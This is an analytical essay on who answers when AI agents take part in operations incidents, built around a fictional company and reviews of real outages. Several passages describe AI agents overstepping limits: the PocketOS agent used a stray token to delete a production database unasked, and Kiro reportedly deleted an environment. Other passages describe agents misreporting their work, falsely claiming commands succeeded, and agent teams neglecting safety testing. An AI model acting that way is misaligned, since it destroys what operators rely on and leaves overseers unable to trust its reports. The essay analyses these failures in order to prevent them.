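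They also argue that the gap consists of several separate gaps. People may be unable to find anyone to blame, or may be unable to explain a decision to each other or to the public. It may also be that nobody has the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. A company can do most about this last gap, because it can assign the duty of prevention before anything happens.

### Three rules for who answers

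Larch considers three rules. Under the approver rule, whoever approved an action answers for it. Under the authority rule, whoever gave the agent its authority answers for how the agent uses it. Under the control rule, each party answers for what it could have controlled.

The approver rule is easy to apply because every approval has a name on it, and it gives approvers a reason to read carefully. But after the wrong drain, it would hold the engineer responsible for the whole outcome, even though their conclusion followed from the graphs they were shown, which were wrong.

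*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had left out the gauge, and managers had kept the reactor running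 for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

Adding an approver can create a crumple zone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with automated swarms in emergencies, warns that requiring a human in the loop may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. An approver who catches as few mistakes as Anthropic's testers did prevents little harm, but still takes the blame under the approver rule for every mistake they miss.

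An approval record shows that somebody with authority accepted a change, but not what they understood about it or whether they reviewed it properly. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation and contract terms of AI coding tools. The terms of one tool, Cursor, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, yet its documentation describes a product that evaluates them itself and records the result as an approval. In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show that a user had done the evaluation the terms require.

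The authority rule assigns responsibility to whoever gave the agent the authority to act. At Larch, this is the policy owner, a manager who sets each action's risk tier and maximum autonomy level. The rule covers actions that the agent takes alone, which have no approver. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* supports a strong version, in which responsibility rests entirely with the people who configure the agent. It also recommends strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, so that a firm can't use the agent's autonomy to avoid liability.

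Strict liability makes sense between Larch and the shops because the shops can't find out which employee made a mistake. Inside the company, the authority rule is too simple, because it would excuse an engineer who approved draining cell B when the request plainly showed that cell C was failing. The policy owner never sees individual requests and could not have stopped the mistake.

The control rule follows Matthias's principle most closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists. A person can have control without operating the machine directly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci set two conditions for meaningful human control, an idea that first came up in debates about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, means that the people and machines together respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved. At Larch, a drain has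 to reflect the shops' need to take payments as well as the agent's goal of clearing an alert. The second, tracing, means that for each action, at least one person understands the system's abilities and limits and knows that they may have to answer for that action.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The legal case centred on the safety driver, who could have intervened. But Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and the state had allowed it to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the state both share the blame and owe the public an explanation.

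The three rules give different answers in four cases at Larch. The platform team in the table runs the agent and the actuation service.

| What goes wrong | Approver rule | Authority rule | Control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels mislead the agent and the engineer | On-call engineer | Policy owner | Monitoring team |
| The engineer approves a drain that the request shows to be wrong | On-call engineer | Policy owner | On-call engineer |
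| The agent, acting alone as its level allows, rolls back a healthy release | Nobody | Policy owner | Policy owner for the level, platform team for the checks |
| The vendor changes the model without notice, and an engineer approves a bad proposal | On-call engineer | Policy owner | Vendor, and the platform team if it could have detected the change |

The control rule assigns responsibility most fairly, but people can abuse it. An engineer could avoid accountability by never opening requests, and a vendor could avoid it by not publishing a version history. When several people each had a little control, they can also blame one another. Larch therefore counts whatever a party would have controlled by doing its assigned duties as under that party's control. The service owner, who manages the payments service, is responsible for anything that isn't someone else's responsibility.

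### When an approver can fairly answer

To have control in Matthias's sense, an approver needs the power to refuse, adequate information, the skill to interpret it, and the time to do so. Choosing freely requires the first, and knowing the relevant facts requires the other three. If any of the four is missing, a careful engineer might approve the same bad request as a careless one, so the approval is poor evidence of carelessness.

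| Condition | What Larch provides | Who answers if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | A refusal stops the action, without a manager's consent | Service owner |
| Information | Current measurements, evidence for and against, and the effect on other cells | Whoever supplied the wrong figure or left it out |
| Time | Five minutes for each request in an outage, and at most ten requests a shift | Policy owner |
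| Skill | Only engineers who have handled a practice incident in the past three months may approve | Service owner |

The engineer who approved draining cell B had the power, time and skill to refuse, but the information on the screen was wrong. Under this table, the monitoring team has to explain the drain, and the engineer only has to describe what the screen showed.

An engineer's formal power to refuse may be weak in practice. If managers question every refusal but never an approval, approving is safer for the engineer. Larch never counts a refusal against anyone, even if the drain would have worked.

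Almost any approver could claim afterwards that they had too little time to judge the request. Larch's requests therefore have a third button, "can't judge", which passes the request to the second on-call engineer. An engineer handling two alarms at three in the morning can use it without penalty, but one who approves the request anyway is responsible for that choice.

### Whether engineers should keep their manual skills

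The skill condition will become harder to meet as agents take over more of the work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to become architects who set the agents' limits, prepare the answers that agents are tested against, and govern their behaviour.

Lisanne Bainbridge made the opposing case in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases its designers could not automate, which are usually the hardest. People also lose the routine practice that would have prepared them for those cases. Tomašev and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and warn that people may stay accountable for outcomes after losing the experience needed to prevent them.

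At Larch, six engineers share about 24 drains a year at 60% load, or four each. If an agent handled 18 of these without help, each engineer would get one a year, and it would probably be one the agent could not handle.

Google's view is convincing for skills such as typing the commands for a drain, which the actuation service does more safely, but less convincing for diagnosis. On Google's own scale, people have to judge the agent's plan at L2 and still handle novel situations at L3. Designing good limits also takes some knowledge of how outages unfold, which engineers have mostly learned by handling them.

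Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do, to keep them in practice. This is expensive in a live outage. On Larch's Tuesday, leaving the drain to the engineer cost an extra $510 in fees. Larch uses drills instead. Every three months, each engineer spends two hours diagnosing a replayed incident without the agent's help and draining a cell by hand in the practice system. This takes 48 hours of staff time a year. Drills can't fully reproduce a real outage, so engineers also take the first look at live faults that aren't affecting customers.

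### Authority and liability along a chain of agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. Larch's agent could ask a database company's agent why connections are running out, and that agent might consult a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the permissions needed for the subtask. An agent that is allowed to drain a cell should not give that permission to a helper that only has to read logs.

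They also borrow the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. That number depends on how difficult and critical the work is and, for agents, on how much the supervisor has to read. At Larch's limit of ten requests a shift, one engineer could supervise five agents that each send two requests, but only two agents that each send five.

In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, liability follows the contracts. If agent C makes a mistake that harms A, A makes its claim against B, which hired C. B can't avoid that claim by blaming C, but it can make its own claim against C. To keep responsibility clear in long delegation chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

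An agent can accept liability only if a company with money backs it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task should put up a deposit and lose it if the work fails. Today's contracts often leave the liability with the user instead. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Treude, who read the terms for nine AI coding tools and found that the providers made users responsible for the correctness of the output. If Larch's vendor has similar terms, Larch may owe the shops compensation and have no claim against the vendor. Larch therefore makes its agent stop and ask an engineer before delegating any change to another company's agent.

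### When each agent leaves safety to the others

People are often less likely to act on a problem in a group than alone, because each expects somebody else to do it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Agents can behave in a similar way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

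In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

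With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs from teams of agents than for those from a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five or less for the two weakest models. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. Testing one agent alone therefore doesn't show how a group of agents will behave, and a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

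Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. Some agents in teams saw the problem but treated it as outside their own part of the work.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, was more effective. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, or by 32 points when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. The document alone added 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they didn't test more.

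The experiment used only Claude models, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender task. A higher score also meant giving safety more weight against cost, so the results don't show that teams make more errors in general. But the remedy is simple enough to copy. At Larch, one agent checks payments in all four cells after every change and can halt any other agent's plan. A named engineer on the platform team is accountable for whether the check works.

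### Larch's responsibility table

Larch writes down who does what before it lets the agent change anything.

| Party | Duty in advance | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Service owner | Gives every duty to a named person; provides on-call cover and training | Harm to the shops, and anything that has no other owner |
| Agent platform team | Runs the agent, the actuation service and the records; re-tests after changes | Checks that fail, permissions wider than the policy allows, and missing records |
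| Policy owner | Sets risk tiers, autonomy levels and limits on requests | Letting the agent act alone on weak evidence, or leaving its level too high after mistakes |
| Approver | Reads each request and approves it, refuses it or passes it on | Approving against evidence that the request showed |
| On-call engineer | Watches the service and stops the agent if it does harm | Failing to respond to an alert, whoever approved the action |
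| Model vendor | Gives notice of model changes and reports known faults, as the contract requires | Breaking the contract |

Each row has one named person and a deputy, because a duty that belongs to a whole team can be neglected, as was the safety goal that Srinivasan and colleagues gave to all eight coders. For the vendor, Larch also names the employee who manages the contract. In a small company, one person may hold several roles, but Larch keeps the policy owner separate from the head of the platform team, who has an interest in showing how much the agent can do.

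The approver and the on-call engineer are often the same person, but the approver's duty ends with the decision, while the on-call engineer's duty to watch the service lasts until the incident is over. An engineer who carries out an agent's suggestion by hand counts as its approver, under the same four conditions. If the suggestion came from an outdated internal wiki, as in one of the Amazon outages that Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes, the wiki's owner is also responsible.

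### Shift handovers

Suppose an engineer approves a staged drain at 17:58, two minutes before the shift ends, and the other cells start to overload at 18:04. The engineer is responsible for approving the drain, and whoever was on call at 18:04 is responsible for the response, so Larch needs to know exactly when one engineer took over from the other.

On-call responsibility passes only when the incoming engineer accepts a list of open incidents, actions in progress, waiting requests and any temporary changes to the agent's authority. The actuation service compiles the list from its records, and the outgoing engineer adds anything missing from them, such as a worry about cell D. The outgoing engineer remains on call until the incoming engineer accepts. If nobody has accepted by 18:10, the service phones the service owner.

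Requests still waiting at the handover lapse. Otherwise the incoming engineer might approve a plan after reading only the previous engineer's notes.

### Actions that nobody approved

If an action had no approver because the agent had permission to act alone, the policy owner answers for the permission and the platform team answers for the checks. The on-call engineer answers only for what happened after an alert, since nobody can fairly expect a sleeping engineer to prevent a drain that took three minutes.

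An agent may also act without the approval it should have had, as when Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine through a route the approval policy didn't cover. At Larch, the platform team is responsible for such actions because it built the route the agent used. An engineer who didn't approve the action isn't responsible just because they were on duty.

When the records don't show whether anyone approved an action, the platform team has to explain the missing record, and the service owner answers to the shops for the harm. Larch does not delay compensation while it looks for the responsible employee.

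### What the law adds

The law mostly governs what a company owes to outsiders and leaves the company to divide the work among its staff. Three laws could affect a company like Larch, depending on where it operates.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. As Farrag and Saber note, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. It also expects overseers to be aware of automation bias and to be able to override or stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties closely resemble Larch's conditions for an approver.

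These duties probably don't apply to Larch's agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as data centres and cloud services. A safety component protects the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that moves payments between cells probably isn't a safety component. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company that may be covered should check which date is in force.

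The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more relevant. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to financial firms in the EU, including licensed payment institutions. Article 5 makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing information technology risks and requires that body to set clear roles. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services from others remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, so Larch could not pass those obligations to its model vendor.

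DORA also requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. It doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change separately. Larch could argue that it's enough for the policy owner to approve a kind of action in advance, but it should ask its regulator before relying on that argument for live payments.

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. In civil claims, it bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. If a Californian shop sued Larch over a wrong drain, Larch could not argue that the agent had acted alone. It could still argue that the drain did not cause the shop's loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

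Larch would need good records to make any of those arguments. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records can't support a judgement about liability unless they show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available, and when somebody could have intervened. For every change, Larch therefore stores the model version, the policy entry that allowed the action, the name of any approver, and the exact request the approver saw. It also stores the time of each step and the last moment when somebody could have stopped the change.

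## Reviewing an incident that a person and an agent caused together

Two days after the wrong drain, Larch's team meets to write the postmortem. They already know that an engineer swapped the labels of cells B and C, the agent proposed draining B, the on-call engineer approved, and about 280 extra payments failed. They also know from the responsibility table who has to explain each part. They still have to work out what to change so that the next wrong label does less harm.

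### What blameless means when an agent took part

Many software companies hold blameless reviews, in which reviewers assume that people did what made sense with the information they had, and ask why the wrong action looked right. An engineer who expects punishment for swapping two labels may leave that detail out, and then nobody adds the check that would catch the next swap. The monitoring team still has to explain its update and repair its process, but Larch doesn't use the review to decide anyone's pay or job.

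The team can be blunt about an agent's mistakes because the agent has no job to lose. But "the model made a mistake" is no better as a conclusion than "human error". The same model will read the same kind of graph next month and could misread it again, and a different model might make the same mistake.

Amazon says its review process, Correction of Error, covers incidents whether or not they affected customers. Larch likewise reviews its agent's wrong proposals, including those an engineer refused. These proposals are more common than outages, and nobody is upset when the team discusses them.

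### What the team needs on record

A person can describe in a meeting what was on the screen, but for the agent, Larch relies on what its systems stored at the time.

| Record | Question it answers | In the wrong drain |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What had the agent read, exactly as it looked then? | A graph labelled B with 40% of payments failing |
| Proposal | What did the agent ask for, before anyone edited it? | Drain cell B |
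| Permissions | What could the agent have done, whatever the policy intended? | Propose the drain, but not run it alone |
| Approver | Who accepted the proposal, and what did the request show? | The on-call engineer, who saw the same graph |
| Model version | Which model should the team test afterwards? | The version in service that afternoon |

The saved evidence matters most here because the monitoring team corrected the labels that same afternoon. Anyone who opens the dashboard today sees cell C failing and wonders how the engineer and the agent both missed it.

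The record must also separate the original fault from any harm the agent added. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts an outage that agents can't handle and make worse by trying to fix it, before any person joins in. Responders would then have to understand both the service and the agents' changes to it, perhaps while the agents are still making more. Larch's timeline therefore shows the number of failing payments just before and after each change.

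### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

If reviewers asked the agent why it chose cell B, it would give a clear answer, but it would write that answer after the event from whatever it can see of its earlier work, because it has no separate memory of why it chose one action over another. The wording of the question can also steer the answer. If somebody asks why it ignored the database errors, it may give a reason even if it never read them.

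An agent can also be wrong about what it did. Vanlightly describes one that ran a series of commands to move some files. The agent reported that every command had worked and the files were in their new directory, but that was wrong.

Larch treats the agent's explanation as a list of things to check. If the agent says it compared all four cells, the tool log will show whether it requested all four graphs. Larch drops any claim it can't check this way.

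A better test is to run the decision again. Larch replays the saved evidence to the same model twenty times with the swapped labels and twenty times with the correct ones. If the agent proposes draining B in all of the first twenty runs and C in nineteen of the second twenty, the swapped labels explain its choice, and the team has little reason to change the agent's instructions. If it often chooses B with the correct labels too, the team has a second problem to fix. The team can't test the engineer this way because the engineer now knows the answer.

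Larch lets an agent assemble the timeline but has people determine the causes. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs but says it still confuses correlation with causation when looking for root causes. With that mistake in a postmortem, the team would repair the wrong thing.

### Decision by decision

The team lists the decisions in the order they happened. For each one, it records whose decision it was, what that person or agent knew, which control could have stopped the harm, and who owned that control. The record of what they knew may include only information that existed before the decision, because hindsight makes warning signs look obvious.

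| Decision | Who held it | What they knew | Control that could have stopped the harm | Owner of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the new labels | Monitoring engineer | The page looked normal, and no cell was failing | A program that compares each label with the cell's own identifier | Monitoring team |
| Propose draining B | Agent | The graph labelled B showed the failures | A second source, such as the load balancer's own error counts | Platform team |
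| Approve the drain | On-call engineer | The same graph | The same second source, shown in the request | Platform team |
| Continue after the first step | Actuation service, under a rule the platform team wrote | Failures had risen by about eight a minute, which was below its limit | A rule that failures must fall after the first step | Platform team |

The engineer and the agent both chose cell B based on the same mislabelled graph, so the agent's choice added no new information. Everyone had taken the match as confirmation because the engineer chose before seeing the agent's proposal.

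The last row is the most useful. With 40% of a cell's 250 payments failing, chance changes the number of failures by about eight from one minute to the next, so a rise of eight looks like noise. But draining a quarter of the right cell's traffic should have removed about 25 failures a minute, and the absence of that drop is much easier to notice than a rise of eight. If the service had checked for the drop, it could have returned the traffic after one step, and the drain would have caused roughly ten payments to fail instead of 280.

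### Why blame does not divide into percentages

After an outage, somebody usually asks how much of it was the agent's fault. A precise-sounding answer such as "40% the agent, 60% the engineer" is often meaningless.

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, shows why. It lasted nearly six hours on 18 November 2025 and had two necessary causes, according to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026). A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which made a file larger than expected. The program that read the file then crashed instead of handling the error. The outage would not have happened if the permissions had stayed the same or if the program had been able to reject the large file, so each cause accounts for 100% of it, and together they account for 200%.

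Larch's drain required the swapped labels, the proposal and the approval. Removing any one of them would have saved about 280 payments, so adding the three savings together gives about 840, three times the actual harm.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up to 100%. It averages what each cause adds to the harm over every order in which the causes could arrive. With three necessary causes, the harm appears only when the last one arrives. Each cause comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the blame. The labels therefore get a share of 93 payments, although correct labels would have saved 280. The shares also depend on how many causes the team lists. Adding a fourth necessary cause, such as the agent's reliance on a single dashboard, reduces each share to a quarter, although nobody's conduct has changed. The method may still be a fair way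 to split a bill between three companies.

The opposite problem arises when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If a faulty script had also been about to drain cell B, stopping only the agent or only the script would not have reduced the outage. By the same reasoning, each would then account for 0% of it.

Larch therefore asks which necessary cause it can remove with the least work, and which removal would prevent the most other incidents. An automatic label check takes an afternoon to set up but catches only wrong labels. Requiring failures to decrease after the first step also catches out-of-date graphs and bad guesses.

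### The AWS Cost Explorer outage, December 2025

The best-known outage attributed to an agent's operations decision is also one of the most disputed. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was responsible. According to GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

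| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Amazon offers no other number |
| Kiro's action | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No comment either way | Unconfirmed |
| Access | Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected | A misconfigured role | Largely agreed |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | "User error", not AI | Disputed |
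| A second AWS outage involving AI | It happened | "Entirely false" | Disputed |

An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion attributed to Kiro.

The two accounts of the cause are more compatible than they look. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the access, but an overly broad role does no harm until someone or something misuses it. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both the broad role and the choice to delete. Either a narrower role or a more cautious choice would have prevented it, though the cautious choice would have left the problem with the role unnoticed. The explanation "user error, not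 AI" wrongly rules out one of the two necessary causes.

Under Larch's method, there were at least three decisions: someone set up the role, someone let Kiro work with it, and Kiro reportedly chose to delete. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it pushes a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). Outsiders can't complete the table because they don't know why that control failed to stop this change, what the engineers saw, or who owned the role.

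Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access and adding other safeguards. The review requirement addresses the access problem whichever account of the incident is right. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run production commands, with or without AI. Larch had already put deleting and recreating an environment in Tier 3, even for a test environment, and its agent doesn't share an engineer's permissions.

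### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. In the longest, which lasted about six hours, customers could not check out or see prices. The Financial Times found that a first draft of the papers for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

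Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say which incident it was, and it has not linked the wiki advice to the six-hour outage, though some coverage does. It attributed that outage to an erroneous software deployment.

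By Amazon's account, the engineer read the AI tool's advice, judged it and made the change, so the AI would not appear in a log of who ran which command. But the engineer would presumably have acted differently without the tool. Even if a person must make every change, the agent can still influence what that person does.

A similar incident happened at Meta the same month. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an agent gave an employee inaccurate technical advice, and that employees had unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said nobody mishandled user data.

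At Larch, such an incident would begin with advice from an agent at L1, the level that only informs and that most teams consider safe. Larch therefore stores advice as carefully as actions. When an engineer runs a command within half an hour of asking the agent about the same system, the record links the command to the question. Each piece of advice also shows the date of the last edit to its source page. An engineer who sees "last edited 2023" has a reason to doubt the advice, even if it is well written.

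Amazon also said that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. That cause matters as much, because a limit on blast radius would have helped whether the bad idea came from the tool, the wiki or the engineer.

Accounts of what Amazon did next also differ. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported that a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* nevertheless presents the extra reviews as fact.

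Later reports describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems, according to internal documents cited in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. NDTV adds that engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. Amazon's denial concerned engineers using AI tools, so these rules don't contradict it if they apply to every change to these systems. The rule in the briefing note does contradict the denial, and public sources don't establish which account is correct.

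### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental companies use for bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, the company that hosted the database, published another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

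The accounts agree on the main events. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for rehearsing changes, when a credential didn't work. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it used the token with Railway's API, the interface that programs use, to delete a storage volume that held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

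| Decision | Who held it | What they knew | Control that could have stopped the harm | Owner of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the easiest token to create a powerful one | Railway | Narrower tokens existed | A narrow default and a clear warning | Railway |
| Keep the token in a file | PocketOS | It was for managing web addresses | Storage that the agent could not read | PocketOS |
| Delete the volume | Agent | Unknown | A limit on the credentials and commands available to it | PocketOS and Cursor |
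| Carry out the deletion at once | Railway's API | The token was valid | The 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had | Railway |

The fourth control is the strongest because it would have delayed the request regardless of whether it came from a confused agent, a tired engineer or someone who had stolen the token. Railway has since added this delay to the API.

The two accounts differ on tokens and backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all and that the backups disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that three narrower kinds of access existed and that Railway also keeps backups at another site. Crane and Railway both have a stake in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting. Railway's admissions therefore deserve the most weight. Railway concedes that its process tended to produce a token with more access than the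 work needed, and that its API deleted data immediately with no way to undo it.

The accounts differ most on whether the data was lost, because they were written at different times. About thirty hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and wrote that every booking made since that backup was gone. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. Later summaries report different stages. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists significant data loss. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, mentions the recovery but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, although Anthropic only supplied the model.

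Much of the coverage dwelt on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it had been given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record". But the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive git commands, which alter a project's version history, and as quoted it does not cover deleting a volume through an API. The agent may have made the guess it described, but reviewers cannot confirm that from any log. They can check the token, the API request and the missing delay without the confession.

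### The November 2026 outages

A larger set of incidents involved AI less directly. In mid-November 2026, outages hit US flights, email and banks, including Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. AI models now find software flaws much faster, and companies are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use them. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly applied patches to the bank outages and to one at the National Security Agency (NSA).

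Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) traced a similar newspaper report to three anonymous sources and found that official explanations from the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that, six days later, the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that real-time patching against AI threats was behind recent glitches. The patch explanation is therefore fairly strong for Bank of America and doubtful for the others.

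If it is right, AI supplied the finding and people made the change, as in the March case at Amazon. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that whoever approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." The volume of work also matters. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Forlini reports that it is unclear what information the AI tools gave the people who approved the fixes. Without that information, a reviewer can't fill in the column for what the approvers knew, and the cases support only a general warning about hurried approvals.

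### What case reports can and cannot show

One good case report can show that a failure is possible and how it happens. The accounts of the PocketOS incident are enough to show that an agent may pick up a credential nobody meant it to use. A team that stores tokens in project files can act on that without knowing how often it happens.

Case reports can't show how often agents or engineers make mistakes, because they don't count the times when nothing went wrong. Suppose Larch's agent makes five bad restarts in a year and its engineers make two. If the agent made 500 restarts in total and the engineers made 50, the agent's error rate is 1% and the engineers' is 4%, even though the agent had more failures. That comparison may still be unfair to the engineers if they handled the restarts that were too difficult for the agent.

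Publicity distorts the sample further. A story about an agent that destroys a database in nine seconds gets much more attention than one about an engineer who does the same, and few companies publish their near misses. The number of reports is also a poor guide. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports on the Cost Explorer outage, but three are news stories that repeat the Financial Times, and another is Amazon's reply. The entry's machine-generated classification also lists AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes.

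Surveys cover more organisations but have a similar gap. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code. If each organisation made 1,000 AI-assisted changes, an outage rate of just 0.16% per change would give that result, because 1 − 0.9984^1000 is about 80%. If each made only 100, the rate would have to be about 1.6%. The survey result fits either rate, and neither rate shows how often code written by people causes outages.

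paddo gives two more figures with the same limitation. In a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code, although 94% rated that code as better than human-written code when they reviewed it. Data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers shows a 31.3% rise in changes that nobody reviewed. As paddo points out, neither source connects a reviewed change to its later failure. Incidents may also have risen simply because there is more code.

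To learn whether agents do worse than people, a company would have to assign the same kinds of incident to both at random and measure the harm per decision. Larch can do this only in drills. Each quarter, it gives six replayed incidents to the agent and to an engineer who hasn't seen them. At that rate, it will take years to detect anything but a large difference.

### Turning a finding into a change

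Larch closes a finding only when it has led to a change in a tier, a permission or a named duty, so advice such as "be more careful with labels" is not enough to close one.

The wrong drain leads to changes in all three. The policy owner amends the entry for draining a cell to require that the dashboard and the load balancer's own error counts point to the same cell. If they don't, the drain moves from Tier 2 to Tier 3, and the agent reports the conflict instead of proposing a plan.

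The agent has been allowed to drain a cell without asking when load is below 50%. Larch withdraws that permission until the agent can read the load balancer's counts. The permission played no part in the incident, but the agent uses the same dashboard to choose which cell to drain, so the swapped labels would have misled it there too, with nobody watching. The platform team also changes the actuation service so that it returns the traffic if failures don't fall after the first step.

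The whole monitoring team had been responsible for checking labels, and each engineer assumed that whoever made the update had checked them. One named engineer, with a deputy, is now responsible.

The wrong proposal also goes on the agent's record as a mistake, even though the agent read the graph correctly. This is because the cost rule uses the rate of wrong proposals from any cause, including bad data. The engineer's approval doesn't count as a missed mistake in the figures on approvers, because nothing in the request could have revealed the error.

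A week later, the team swaps the labels in the practice system and reruns the incident. The team keeps the postmortem open until the service stops the drain after one step and returns the traffic to cell B.
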